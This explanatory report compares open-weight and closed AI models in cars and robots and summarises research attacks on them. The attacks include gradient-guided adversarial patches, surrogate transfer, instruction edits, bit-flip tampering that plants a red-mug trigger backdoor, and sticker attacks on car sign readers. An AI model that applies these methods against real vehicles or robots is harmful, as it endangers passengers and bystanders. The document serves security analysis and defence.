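# Open-weight AI models and closed AI products in vehicles and robots: the risks to the people who use them

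## What separates an open-weight model from a closed AI product, and who are the third-party users?

Cars with driver assistance, robotaxis, delivery robots and some household robots use machine-learning models to turn camera images into steering, braking or arm movements. Some of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers that determine how the model behaves, run it on their own computer and change it. Others are part of closed products, whose makers keep the model, and usually the rest of the software, to themselves. Tesla's driver assistance and Waymo's robotaxis are closed products. The American company comma.ai makes an open driver-assistance system, openpilot, that owners fit to cars they already have.

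Engineers, security researchers and governments disagree about whether open-weight models or closed products are safer. Much of the disagreement concerns people who will never download a model or sign a contract with the company that made one. These people ride in the car, live with the robot, or cross the road in front of one of them.

### What a copy of the weights lets someone do

A model of this kind is a long series of arithmetic operations that use millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the model, the developer gives it an example, such as a camera clip paired with what a human driver did next, measures the error in the model's answer, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough examples, the developer stops training and the weights stay fixed. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration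 (NTIA), in a report required by a 2023 executive order, describes weights as the numerical values a model has learned in pursuit of its developer's objective.

The model computes y = f(x, w), where x is the camera image, w is the weights and y is the output movement. Developers often publish the general form of f. The data and computing power go into finding a good w.

Anyone with a copy of both can pick any x and compute y as often as they like, without being monitored. They can also see every step of the calculation. Because each step is ordinary arithmetic, they can work out how much y would change if one pixel of x changed slightly, and do so for all the pixels at once. Someone who has only the finished machine must find this out by trial and error. A safety tester can use this information to see which parts of a scene the model relies on, and an attacker can use the same information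 to design an adversarial example, which is an input altered deliberately to make the model misread it.

People who have a model's weights can also change them. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, adapts an existing model for far less than it cost to train. Physical Intelligence (2025), an American robotics company, released the weights of π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and instructions and outputs movements. In the company's own experiments, between 1 and 20 hours of robot data were enough to fine-tune π0 for a variety of tasks. Some of the changes NTIA lists need no new data, such as storing the weights at lower precision, deleting some of them, or merging several models into one.

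A downloaded model is of little use to someone who cannot run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the release of a component from practical access to it. It reports that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight NVIDIA H100 processors, which cost at least $200,000 before servers. Robot models are much smaller. The documentation for Physical Intelligence's *openpi*, the repository that holds π0 and its successor π0.5, lists a graphics card with more than 8 gigabytes of memory for running a model and more than 22.5 gigabytes for fine-tuning it by a lighter method. One high-end gaming card can do both. Full fine-tuning takes more than 70 gigabytes, which requires a data-centre processor. The hardware barrier that keeps most people from using the largest open language models therefore hardly exists for these robot models, though a person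 still needs a robot to do anything physical with one.

A developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. The French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that, as NTIA notes, has no central point of control. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional, since a developer can still open a closed model later. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see what people do with it or block a user who does something dangerous with it.

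### Open weights, open source and two kinds of closed

Tse and colleagues prefer "open-weight" to the common label "open source" for most downloadable models, because the releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. An outside tester with the weights can establish that a driving model brakes late for people pushing prams at dusk, but needs the training data to learn whether it included any such scenes. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about research on language models. Open weights are enough to measure what a fixed model does, but explaining the mechanism behind it sometimes requires the data or the training code as well.

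"Closed" also covers two arrangements. The first is a hosted model, which runs on the maker's servers and which customers reach over the internet. A robot using one sends its camera images to the server and receives movement commands back. Physical Intelligence now offers its newest models this way, through a beta service announced in October in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). A customer uploads data, the company fine-tunes the model on computers it manages, and the customer's robots query the result through a hosted gateway. The customer gets a model adapted to its robots but doesn't hold the weights.

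The second is a closed product that carries its model inside the machine. The weights are stored on a chip in the owner's garage or living room, and the maker relies on locks, encryption and contract terms to keep the owner from reading them. The machine can keep working when the connection drops, and does not have to send every camera frame to a server. But a curious or hostile person can buy one and take it apart, which they could not do with a data centre.

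Hosting also lets the maker change the model without touching the robot. Physical Intelligence presents rapid model updates as an advantage, and they are one for a customer who wants a better robot. They are less welcome to anyone who has tested the robot and wants the results to remain valid. Michaelov and colleagues point to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, hosted language models from OpenAI, whose performance at recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. A maker can also change a model that runs on the machine itself by sending an over-the-air update, a software change delivered through a network. A downloaded copy of a model stays the same until its holder changes it.

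### Openness belongs to parts

Besides a model, a car or robot relies on control code that turns the model's output into motor commands, firmware in the brakes and steering, recorded training data, and often a cloud service that collects logs and sends updates. Each of these can be open or closed independently of the others.

openpilot is a good example because it is about as open as anything on the road. According to comma's documentation for *openpilot*, it upgrades the driver assistance in more than 300 supported cars, and most of the software carries the permissive MIT licence. Yet an owner who installs it does not get everything. kvynlim, in *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, an unofficial reading of the code, found the trained weights and the programs for running them, but no code for training the "world model", the learned simulator of driving video behind the current system.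 That stays on comma's internal systems. The car's own firmware still belongs to the carmaker. Driving data, including video from the road-facing cameras, goes to comma's servers by default, although the owner can switch this off. comma sells the device that runs the software and at the same time describes the software as alpha-quality, for research only and "not a product".

The part that matters most for safety may be separate from the model. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post from an earlier generation of its hardware, comma explains that a small board called the panda sits between the driving computer and the car. The board passes commands on only while cruise control is engaged, stops when the driver touches the brake, and limits the computer's steering and speed commands. For this reason, comma invites owners to experiment freely with the model but asks them not to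 change the panda code or the camera system that checks whether the driver is paying attention. This argument makes sense for a system with an attentive driver, because the software can always safely do nothing. It does not apply to a robotaxi, where nobody is ready to take the wheel and doing nothing at 60 miles an hour could cause a crash.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a family of driving models, mixes open and closed parts differently. The models are VLAs that use video from several cameras to plan a path for the next 6.4 seconds and explain the manoeuvre in writing. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page last updated in August, lists "Alpamayo is open source" as a common error. The source code is open source, but the weights come under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive Linux Foundation licence that has not been approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open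 source. NVIDIA keeps the training data private, including the roughly 115,000 hours of driving video used for the largest model, Alpamayo 2 Super. It publishes a separate set of 1,700 hours under a revocable licence that lapses twelve months after download.

NVIDIA intends the published models as "teachers" that run in a data centre rather than in cars. A carmaker uses them to train a smaller "student" model for the vehicle, a process known as distillation, and is free to keep that student closed. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* judges the release genuinely open by the industry's standards, but adds that NVIDIA benefits commercially when the smaller versions run on its in-vehicle chips. As of August 2026, NVIDIA counted more than 600,000 downloads and warned against reading them as deployments. It expected the first production vehicles with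 distilled Alpamayo models around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Licences also need to be read part by part. OpenVLA, a VLA for robot arms from Stanford, Berkeley, Google DeepMind and the Toyota Research Institute, is listed under the MIT licence. But it contains Meta's Llama-2, a language model with its own licence, whose terms may bind anyone who builds on OpenVLA. LeRobot, Hugging Face's collection of open robotics tools, includes *pi052 base*, a repackaging of π0.5. Its model card gives Google's Gemma licence, because π0.5 derives from a Google model. For humanoid robots, NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7 in April as an open model with commercial licensing, and had made it available through LeRobot by July. In a Hugging Face post, *License not Apache 2.0 ?*, the would-be user hrayo712 was unsure which licence applied, because NVIDIA's code page gave Apache 2.0 and its model card gave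 the NVIDIA Open Model License.

| System | Weights | Licence | Limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot, driver assistance | Downloadable | MIT for most of the software | No training code for the world model; the car's firmware stays with the carmaker | *openpilot*; kvynlim |
| OpenVLA, robot arms | Downloadable | MIT, with Llama-2 inside | Llama-2's own terms may apply | OpenVLA |
| π0 and π0.5, various robots | Downloadable | Gemma licence for π0.5 | Built for the company's own robots; may not work on others | Physical Intelligence; LeRobot |
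| Physical Intelligence's newest models | Hosted by the company | Access through a beta service | Customers can adapt the models but not read the weights | Physical Intelligence |
| Alpamayo, driving | Downloadable after accepting terms | OpenMDW-1.1 for weights, Apache-2.0 for code | Private training data; cars run smaller derived models | NVIDIA |
| GR00T N1.7, humanoid robots | Downloadable | Commercial use allowed; Apache 2.0 or NVIDIA's own licence, depending on the page | Early-access release | NVIDIA; hrayo712 |

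### One delivery robot and the people around it

Suppose a research company, the developer, trains a VLA for small wheeled robots and publishes the weights. The developer knows what went into the training data and can release a better version next year, but it has no list of the people who downloaded this version.

A second company downloads the model and builds a pavement delivery robot around it. Companies that build someone else's model into a vehicle, robot or service are called integrators. This one records fifteen hours of its prototype driving around a suburb, fine-tunes the model on the recordings, compresses the result to fit a cheap chip, and writes the software for the motor control and emergency stop. Then it encrypts the software and puts its own name on the robot. The integrator can read and change nearly everything in the robot, but it cannot see the developer's training data.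 If that data contained few wheelchairs, the integrator will find out through testing or an accident.

A supermarket chain leases forty of the robots and operates them. Its staff see a map, battery levels and video clips of incidents. They can redraw a route, lower the top speed or take a robot out of service, but they cannot open the model or explain why a robot hesitated at a particular kerb. Customers see only an app, an arrival time and a lid that unlocks. A pedestrian who steps around the robot has no app, has agreed to no terms of service, and can influence the robot only by changing what its cameras see.

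The customer and the pedestrian are third-party users, people who use or are exposed to an AI product without having built, trained or configured it. The word "user" fits pedestrians loosely, since they may not want the robot on the pavement, but they bear the same physical risk as customers and usually have less say. Whether someone is a third-party user depends on their role, not on how open the machine is. A driver who rewrites parts of openpilot is no longer a third-party user of that car, but the passenger in the back seat and the cyclist in the next lane still are.

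The people downstream of the integrator have no reason to suspect that the robot runs on a model anyone can download. They see it as a closed product, and they are right. NTIA describes this arrangement, in which a company customises an open base model into a closed consumer-facing system. Real supply chains can be longer than the one in the invented example. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that Physical Intelligence built π0.7, a later model than those in its open repository, on Google's open Gemma3 language model, adding a smaller component that generates the robot's motions. A company that put π0.7 into a robot would be relying on Google's model as well as Physical Intelligence's.

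The public cannot rely on licence terms to learn about any of this. OpenMDW-1.1, the licence on Alpamayo, requires anyone who redistributes the model to keep the agreement and the notices of origin, but NVIDIA says it places no conditions on the model's outputs. A carmaker that trains a student model purely on those outputs might therefore not have to give anyone notice. Even where a notice is required, passengers are unlikely to look for it in a file deep in the car's software.

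### Who can see inside, and which machine is at risk

Security researchers classify attackers and testers by their access to a system. Someone with white-box access can read the model's weights and internal workings, while someone with black-box access can only give the system inputs and watch what it does. The same delivery robot is therefore white-box to the integrator's engineers and black-box to the supermarket, the customer and a stranger holding up a printed sign.

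Many kinds of access fall between fully open and fully closed. A customer of a hosted service may be able to fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, and NTIA notes that people have bypassed the safeguards of closed language models this way. For machines built on open models, a more important case is an attacker who has white-box access to the base model but only black-box access to the product, which contains a fine-tuned, compressed version of that model.

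Openness can harm a third-party user in two ways, and people arguing about open release often confuse them. In the first, the model is the target: an attacker downloads the model that the delivery robot runs, studies it at leisure, and looks for something that makes the robot swerve. This endangers people near that robot or near others running the same model. Researchers have tried this kind of attack on several open robot models.

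In the other, an attacker uses the open model as a tool against a machine that belongs to someone else. An attacker who cannot access a closed car's vision system might prepare an attack on an available model, called a surrogate, and hope for transfer, meaning that the attack also works on the car. Or the attacker might use a general language model to help search for flaws in the cloud service behind a fleet of robots. The victim may own nothing that contains an open model.

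The two routes call for different protection. Buying a closed car gives a family some defence against the first route, because it doesn't hand attackers a copy of the car's driving model. It doesn't help against the second, since the tools are already on other people's computers and stay there whatever the family buys. Likewise, if a carmaker withdrew its own open model from sale and replaced it with a secret one, attackers would still have all their other surrogates.

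A closed product with an open model inside is exposed by both routes. An attacker who guesses which model the integrator started from can download it and use it as a close stand-in for the target. Only experiments can show how much of the resemblance remains after fine-tuning and compression.

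## What can an attacker do with a copy of the weights?

In the simplest case, an attacker has downloaded the exact model that a robot runs. The attacker cannot access the robot's computer but can put something in front of its camera, and wants a picture that makes the robot move wrongly. Most pictures wouldn't work, and there are too many to try them all. A copy of the weights makes the search far shorter.

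### A calculation with a thousand inputs

Suppose a very simple braking model reads the brightness of 1,000 pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies each brightness x by a weight w, which is either +0.1 or −0.1, and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

The car brakes if the score s is above zero. In the scene ahead, s is 0.5, so the car should brake. An attacker wants to stop it from braking without changing any pixel by more than 0.01, a change a person would hardly notice.

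An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a weight of +0.1 by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a weight of −0.1 by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so all 1,000 changes together lower it by 1.0. The score falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and the car doesn't brake.

An attacker without the weights has to guess whether to brighten or darken each pixel. About half the guesses raise the score and half lower it, so their effects nearly cancel. The score typically shifts by 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03, and the car still brakes.

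The informed attacker therefore does about 30 times better with changes of the same size. In a model like this one, the advantage is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for robot models, contains about 150,000 numbers, which would make the advantage nearly 400-fold.

A real robot model behaves almost like a plain sum when the changes to the picture are very small. The slope of the output with respect to each pixel takes the place of the +0.1 or −0.1, and the full list of slopes is called the gradient. The slopes shift a little after each change, so the attacker recalculates them before making the next one.

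An attacker can also learn the slopes without a copy of the weights. In the toy model, an attacker who could read the exact score would need only 1,001 tries to recover every weight, by changing one pixel at a time. Someone at the roadside who sees only whether the car brakes learns much less from each try. The number of tries that a copy of the weights saves therefore depends on what the attacker could otherwise observe.

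### From pixels to a printed patch

Most attacks on robots use a physical patch, a printed picture that covers a small part of the camera's view, because nobody outside the robot can adjust every pixel its camera records. The picture can look like anything, and the attacker applies the same calculation to its pixels alone. Because the robot and the objects around it move, the attacker usually computes the patch from many recorded images so that one fixed print will work in many scenes.

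Making a robot fail is easier than making it do a chosen thing, because many wrong movements will ruin a task but only a few sequences of movements will, say, pick up a particular object. Researchers call the first kind of attack untargeted and the second targeted. However, some attacks labelled targeted only hold part of the arm's motion at a chosen value, such as zero, and the researchers then count how often the robot fails its task. Success in these tests doesn't show that an attacker can make the robot carry out a different task.

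### Experiments on open robot models

In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) used full access to OpenVLA's weights to attack it with patches added to its input images. They tested versions of the model on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with 500 runs in each of four groups of tasks. The robot failed in 23.5% of runs with no patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. With the strongest patch, which covered about 5% of the image, it failed every time.

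Wang and colleagues then tested a patch on a real arm, a Universal Robots UR10e, in 100 trials of tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate and turning a pot upright. The robot failed in about 43% of them. The trials included only tasks that the robot could do without the patch, so a basic inability to do the tasks does not explain the failures. The patch was still less effective than in simulation, where the same kind of patch had made every attempt fail.

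OpenVLA picks each movement from a fixed set of values. Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 instead begin with random numbers and refine them into a movement over ten steps. Earlier tests had suggested that this design resists attack, but Tae and Lee (2026) argue in *DRIFT* that the earlier attackers had ignored the refinement process. With the weights, Tae and Lee could calculate how a patch disturbs that process.

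In simulation, with 100 runs per group of tasks, Tae and Lee's patch made π0 fail 99.8% of the tasks it otherwise completed. A patch of the same size with a random pattern made it fail 3.7%, and one made by Wang and colleagues' method made it fail 13.2%. The newer π0.5 failed 99.3% of its tasks, but only with a larger patch, against 6.5% with a random one. A model's good record against existing attacks may therefore be weak evidence that it can withstand an attack designed around its internals. Tae and Lee needed no special equipment and made each patch on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

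In the five runs that Tae and Lee examined closely, the gripper closed within the first seven control steps, long before the arm was near any object. The arm then wandered around with its gripper shut. The patch made the robot fail but did not give the attacker control of it, and Tae and Lee don't claim that it did. They describe the patch as a sticker for the gripper, but they pasted it into the simulated camera image and did not try it on a physical robot. A patch made for one of the two models also did not work well on the other.

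Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, came closer to controlling the robot. They counted an attack as successful only if the robot completed a different task chosen by the attacker while the user's instruction stayed the same. Across five models in simulation, their patches succeeded in about half the runs, including runs with object arrangements they had not used to prepare the patch.

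They repeated the test on an SO-101 arm running a version of GR00T, with a printed patch on the wall. The user told the arm to pick up a toy bee, but in 8 of 15 trials it picked up a watch instead. Without the patch, it picked up the bee in all 15 trials. An older attack caused the same switch in 4 of 15 trials. With so few trials, the difference between the two attacks could easily be chance, but the results are stronger evidence that such attacks can work on a physical robot.

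Ye and colleagues build the patch by checking what the model would do if given the attacker's instruction, so an attacker can only redirect a robot towards tasks it can already do. For a household robot, these might include opening a drawer or turning on a stove. The attack can also depend on the user's wording. On one model, InstructVLA, the attack's success rate fell from 72.8% to 19.6% when the researchers paraphrased the user's instruction. On five others, under an attack that altered the whole camera image, paraphrasing made little difference.

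### How much do the weights add?

All of these attackers had white-box access, so their results cannot show whether they needed it. In the University of Pennsylvania study *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues attacked three language-controlled robot systems, each with a different level of access. They often succeeded at every level, so the weights were not always necessary. But the study doesn't show how much the weights would have helped, because the systems differed and the attackers used only text, even where they could have used the weights.

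A fairer comparison uses the same robot model and varies only the attacker's access. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, in simulation, with OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a variant of π0. They used the weights in one condition, and in the other could only submit images and instructions and see the movements the model proposed. They tested their own method, which produces patches that look like ordinary pictures, and an adapted version of Wang and colleagues' targeted attack.

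| Model and attack method | Failures, patch made with weights | Failures, patch made without weights | Failures, harmless picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, older method | 99.8% | 42.3% | 39.5% |
| OpenVLA, newer method | 100% | 86.0% | 39.5% |
| π0-FAST, older method | 58.0% | 31.3% | 20.8% |
| π0-FAST, newer method | 100% | 100% | 20.8% |

The last column is important because even a harmless picture in the camera's view makes these models fail more often. With the newer method, the advantage of having the weights was only 14 percentage points on one model, and there was no advantage on the other. The older method's result against OpenVLA would, on its own, have made the weights seem almost essential, because without them the attack did barely better than a harmless picture.

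The attack still takes longer without the weights. Han and colleagues used about 200,000 queries to make one patch without them, which would take more than two days at one query a second. With the weights, their method reached high failure rates within minutes on one data-centre processor. An attacker without the weights can use fewer queries, but the patch may be less effective. In one test, cutting the queries to a sixteenth lowered the failure rate from 100% to 49%.

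Even without the weights, Han and colleagues could feed the model any image they liked and see the exact movement it proposed. Most outsiders have less access than that. A pedestrian beside a delivery robot, for example, can do neither. Attackers who can give a robot instructions can also try changing the wording. *SABER* (2026) reports making VLAs fail in simulation through small edits to the instruction, again without gradients.

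Han and colleagues also printed a patch and tested it on a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm froze when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it, and froze again when they put it back. They tested only one task, but the result suggests that an attacker could stop and restart a robot at will with a printed patch.

### Altering the weights inside someone else's robot

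Unlike a patch, tampering changes the model itself, so the attacker needs a way into the victim's machine as well as a copy of the weights. Editing a downloaded copy doesn't affect robots that run another copy. An attacker could instead publish a doctored version, but it would reach a product only if a careless integrator picked the wrong download.

A more exotic attack changes the weights in the memory of a robot that is already running. A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, ones and zeros. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory cells so rapidly that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring cells, which the program has no permission to change. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how many bits an attacker would have to flip to disable a robot. They assumed that an untrusted program shares the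 robot's memory, that the robot has no effective check for changes to that memory, and that the attacker knows the weights.

As in the toy calculation, an attacker who knows the weights can do more damage with a few well-chosen changes than with many random ones. In simulation, three chosen flips reduced OpenVLA's success on one group of tasks from 88% to zero in 50 runs. After 300 random flips, the robot still succeeded 80% of the time. π0 needed about 100 chosen flips, and π0.5 needed about 300.

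Gao and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that ran a version of π0.5 and had to place a block in a bowl. It succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with its normal weights, in 16 of 20 after 100 random changes, and in none of 20 after changes equivalent to 100 chosen flips. This is strong evidence that a tiny alteration can make a working robot fail, but it doesn't show that a remote attacker could make the alteration, because a collaborator wrote the changes into the model with ordinary software. Gao and colleagues say they did not test making the changes through a hardware fault. They cite an earlier attack on graphics memory that achieved eight flips, which would be enough for OpenVLA if the attacker hit the right bits, but far too few for π0.

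A robot that works normally until a particular object appears would be more worrying than one that fails at everything, which would not stay in use for long. Gao and colleagues tried to produce this behaviour but could not, because their changes also ruined the robot's ordinary performance. By November, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlipVLA*, had produced it in simulation by flipping 68 bits. When the trigger object was in view, their attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time on a version of OpenVLA and on GR00T N1.7. When the scene contained no added objects, the robots' success rate fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

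In one set of tests the trigger was a red mug. The altered robot never completed its task with the red mug in view, but it succeeded about 95% of the time with a green mug of the same shape. With an orange mug it succeeded between 65% and 83% of the time, depending on how the mug stood. An owner who tested the robot without a red mug would probably find nothing wrong. However, Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the weights, flip chosen bits in the victim's computer memory and put the trigger where the robot will see it, which is a lot to assume for a robot in a home kitchen.

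Weights can be protected against tampering without being kept secret. When Gao and colleagues protected 3.1% of OpenVLA's weights from change and let the attacker search the rest again, the robot still succeeded in 60% of runs after 100 flips. The same approach failed on π0, where the attacker found other vulnerable weights. Checking all the weights for changes would cover both models. For a model with 7 billion weights, Gao and colleagues estimate that one simple scheme would take about 0.9 gigabytes of extra memory, plus the time for the checks. This would be a burden on a cheap robot, but it is possible.

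### From the laboratory to a kitchen or a pavement

Most of these experiments gave the attacker a convenient place to put the patch. Wang and colleagues chose a place for it in each group of simulated tasks and kept it there. Tae and Lee's patch always sat over the gripper, at the same point in the wrist camera's image, so a real attacker would have to touch the robot to attach it. Ye and colleagues fixed their print to one spot on a wall. To attack a robot in a home, a stranger would have to get the patch inside, put it where the camera would see it, and hope that nobody moved it. A pavement robot is easier to reach, but it passes a poster in seconds and sees it from a changing angle.

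Lighting and print quality can also weaken these attacks, but they do not make robots safe from them. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) tested three-dimensional objects with adversarial surfaces, which were designed in simulation and then physically made. Lighting, shadows and print quality weakened the attack slightly, but the objects still misled the robot. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026), a printed patch cut the success rate of a real PiPER arm from 72% to 23%, with 100 trials per condition. These were tabletop tests, so they do not give a failure rate for a street in the rain.

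Whether an attack injures someone also depends on the safeguards between the model and the motors. Wang and colleagues list the usual protections for people near robots: limits on force and speed, zones the arm may not enter, and systems that detect a collision. A controller that enforces such limits can work even when the model is entirely wrong, much as comma's panda board limits openpilot's steering commands. The robot still wouldn't put the carrot on the plate, which the experiment would count as a failure, but the controller might prevent an injury.

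How well a controller works depends on the attack. On recorded scenes, Gao and colleagues found that 30 chosen flips pushed 60% of OpenVLA's commands outside their normal range. A controller could catch many of those. With only three flips, the model reversed the command to the gripper at 99% of steps while the arm's motion hardly changed. A controller that checks speed and force would detect little wrong, and the robot would drop whatever it was holding. The arm that picked up a watch instead of a toy bee presents the same problem, because picking up a watch is a normal movement.

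The success rates are also a poor measure of the danger to people nearby, because they count completed tasks, not injuries. Wang and colleagues saw erratic movements that they considered dangerous to people, while Han and colleagues' arm stopped moving, yet both count as failures. A bystander might notice the odd behaviour and press the stop button, or might already be leaning across the arm's path. Nearly all of this evidence comes from arms bolted to tables, where freezing is usually the safest way to fail, but a car that froze on a motorway would put its passengers in danger.

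## Do attacks prepared on open models work on closed products?

Most of the attackers in these experiments had the target model's weights, or could feed it images and read its answers. Someone who wants to fool a car that runs a closed model usually has neither kind of access. They can still prepare an attack on an open surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the car.

Researchers have often tested whether attacks prepared on one open model work on another, but they have tested such attacks less often on machines people can buy. An attack's success on open models has been a poor predictor of its success on these products. Some attacks that did well on open models failed completely on the products, while some that did poorly worked.

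### Why an attack can carry over

The simple braking model described earlier, with its 1,000 weights of +0.1 or −0.1 and its score of 0.5, gives a rough idea of how alike two models must be for an attack to work on both. Suppose the attacker doesn't know the car's weights but has a surrogate whose weights have the same sign for 80% of the pixels. The attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the surrogate's score. This lowers the car's score by 0.001 for each of the 800 pixels where the signs match and raises it by 0.001 for each of the other 200. The car's score falls by 0.6, to −0.1, and the car doesn't brake.

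If the signs agree for only 70% of the pixels, the score falls by 0.4 and the car brakes, so a modest loss of resemblance can make the attack fail. The attacker can make up for a poor surrogate by altering the picture more. At 70% agreement, changing each pixel by 0.02 lowers the score by 0.8, which is enough to stop the car from braking, but a person is more likely to notice the changes.

Real models resemble each other for several reasons. Developers often train on the same public images, and many start from the same open base model. Even models that share neither have to learn some of the same visual features, since any model that recognises stop signs will probably respond to red octagons.

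Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, measured this resemblance between VLAs. They compared the models' features, which are the numbers a model computes from an image before it settles on a movement. A single linear formula accounted for about 65% of the variation in one model's features, given the other's. They then proved that if such a formula roughly holds, a patch that shifts the surrogate's features by a distance d must shift the victim's by at least

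σd − ε

Here σ describes how much of a shift remains, in the worst case, after the formula is applied, and ε accounts for what the formula leaves out. This explains why it is sensible to prepare an attack by shifting the surrogate's features as far as possible. That approach guarantees little when σ is close to zero or ε is large, and a shift in the features does not always ruin the movement.

### Patches that cross between robot models

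Lu and colleagues prepared patches on OpenVLA and tried them on other models in LIBERO, the simulated robot-arm tasks used in many of the earlier experiments. They used two versions of OpenVLA as surrogates, one fine-tuned on one group of the LIBERO tasks and the other trained on recordings of real robots. Each patch covered about 5% of the image. The percentages below are the share of tasks completed, averaged over four groups of tasks with 100 runs each.

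| Victim | Relation to OpenVLA | No patch | Patch from the LIBERO surrogate | Patch from the real-recordings surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft-w | Same base, fine-tuned on all four groups together | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-oft | Same base, a separate version for each group | 97% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | Different base, training data and design | 92% | 86% | 83.5% |

The patches seriously damaged the performance of the models built on OpenVLA but had very little effect on π0. Even π0's small drop of 6 to 8.5 percentage points may have little to do with transfer. In the earlier white-box experiments on OpenVLA, a patch of random noise lowered that model's performance by about five points simply by being in the image. Lu and colleagues report no test of a random-noise patch on π0, so most of its drop could have the same cause.

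The attack's success also depends on how the patch is made. OpenVLA-oft-w completed between 41% and 69% of its tasks against patches made with six older methods on the LIBERO surrogate, but under 6% against the new method. The patch's size matters too, which is consistent with the toy model. With the real-recordings surrogate, enlarging the patch from 5% to 10% of the image reduced OpenVLA-oft's success rate from 61.5% to about 21%.

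Lu and colleagues also tried a patch on a physical robot, in a few trials of three tasks, and it failed every time. They don't name the model that ran the robot, so the trials can't show whether a shared base affected the result.

Transfer between driving models can also be weak. *UniAda* (2026) prepared attacks on the driving model CILRS and applied them to another, CILR. All three methods it compared transferred poorly, which it attributes to the fact that the attacks were fitted to the first model's internal structure.

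### Black-box tests on open models

Some attackers don't need a surrogate model. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) built a collection of attacks called VLA-Fool and tested it in simulation on a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA. Several of the attacks were black-box, meaning they used no knowledge of the model's internals. Adding a misleading opening to the instruction made the robot fail about 41% of its tasks, and adding a string of meaningless code at the end made it fail 82%. Scattering black and white specks over the camera image caused the highest failure rate of the black-box attacks, about 85%.

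Yan and colleagues don't give a failure rate without an attack to compare these numbers with. In other tests on LIBERO, OpenVLA failed about 23.5% of its tasks with no attack. If the same holds here, the misleading opening did some harm and the specks did a lot. But specks of this kind are added inside the image file, and a passer-by has no obvious way to put them there.

The attack in *SABER* also changes only the instruction. It uses a language model trained to make small edits, with simulated robots' responses as feedback on which edits work. *SABER* tested the attack on six VLAs, including π0, π0.5 and an earlier version of GR00T, each of which normally completed more than 90% of its tasks. On average, the edits reduced task success by 20.6% and made the robots take 55% more steps.

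They also increased violations of safety constraints by 33%. These violations include collisions, excessive force and joints pushed past their limits, so they matter more to a person standing beside the robot than the number of unfinished tasks does. However, most strangers cannot edit the instructions a household robot receives, let alone practise an attack on it.

Both studies accurately describe their attacks as black-box, but they tested open models without using the weights, rather than closed products. The three models in Lu and colleagues' table were also open and attacked without using their weights. The results show that hiding the weights would not have protected these models. It remains unclear from these tests how the attacks would affect a machine on sale, which may combine many camera frames, check one component against another, or store what it detected a few seconds ago.

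### Four cars on a car-park roof

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published attacks work on cars that people could buy. They borrowed or rented four recent cars from four of the best-selling brands in the United States. All four used a camera to read road signs and show them on the dashboard. To protect the manufacturers, they name five models, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, and do not reveal which one they did not test.

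The researchers chose the three published attacks that make a sign vanish from a car's display and had already transferred between models in physical tests. Nobody had released the code, so they rebuilt each attack from its paper with advice from the original authors. They prepared each attack on two open object detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed it as stickers for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign.

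Of the four cars, one could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits, and one could read both, which gave five functions to attack. With three attacks and two surrogates, that made 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of an empty car park, on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

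The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the three attacks.

The other two combinations worked in all three runs. Both targeted the stop-sign display of the car that could read both kinds of sign, but they used different attacks and different surrogates. The papers introducing those two attacks had reported transfer rates of 18.9% and 46.1%. The third attack's paper had reported 89.8%, including success against an unnamed commercial car, yet that attack failed in every test. A buyer could not have guessed from the published figures which attack to worry about or which car to avoid.

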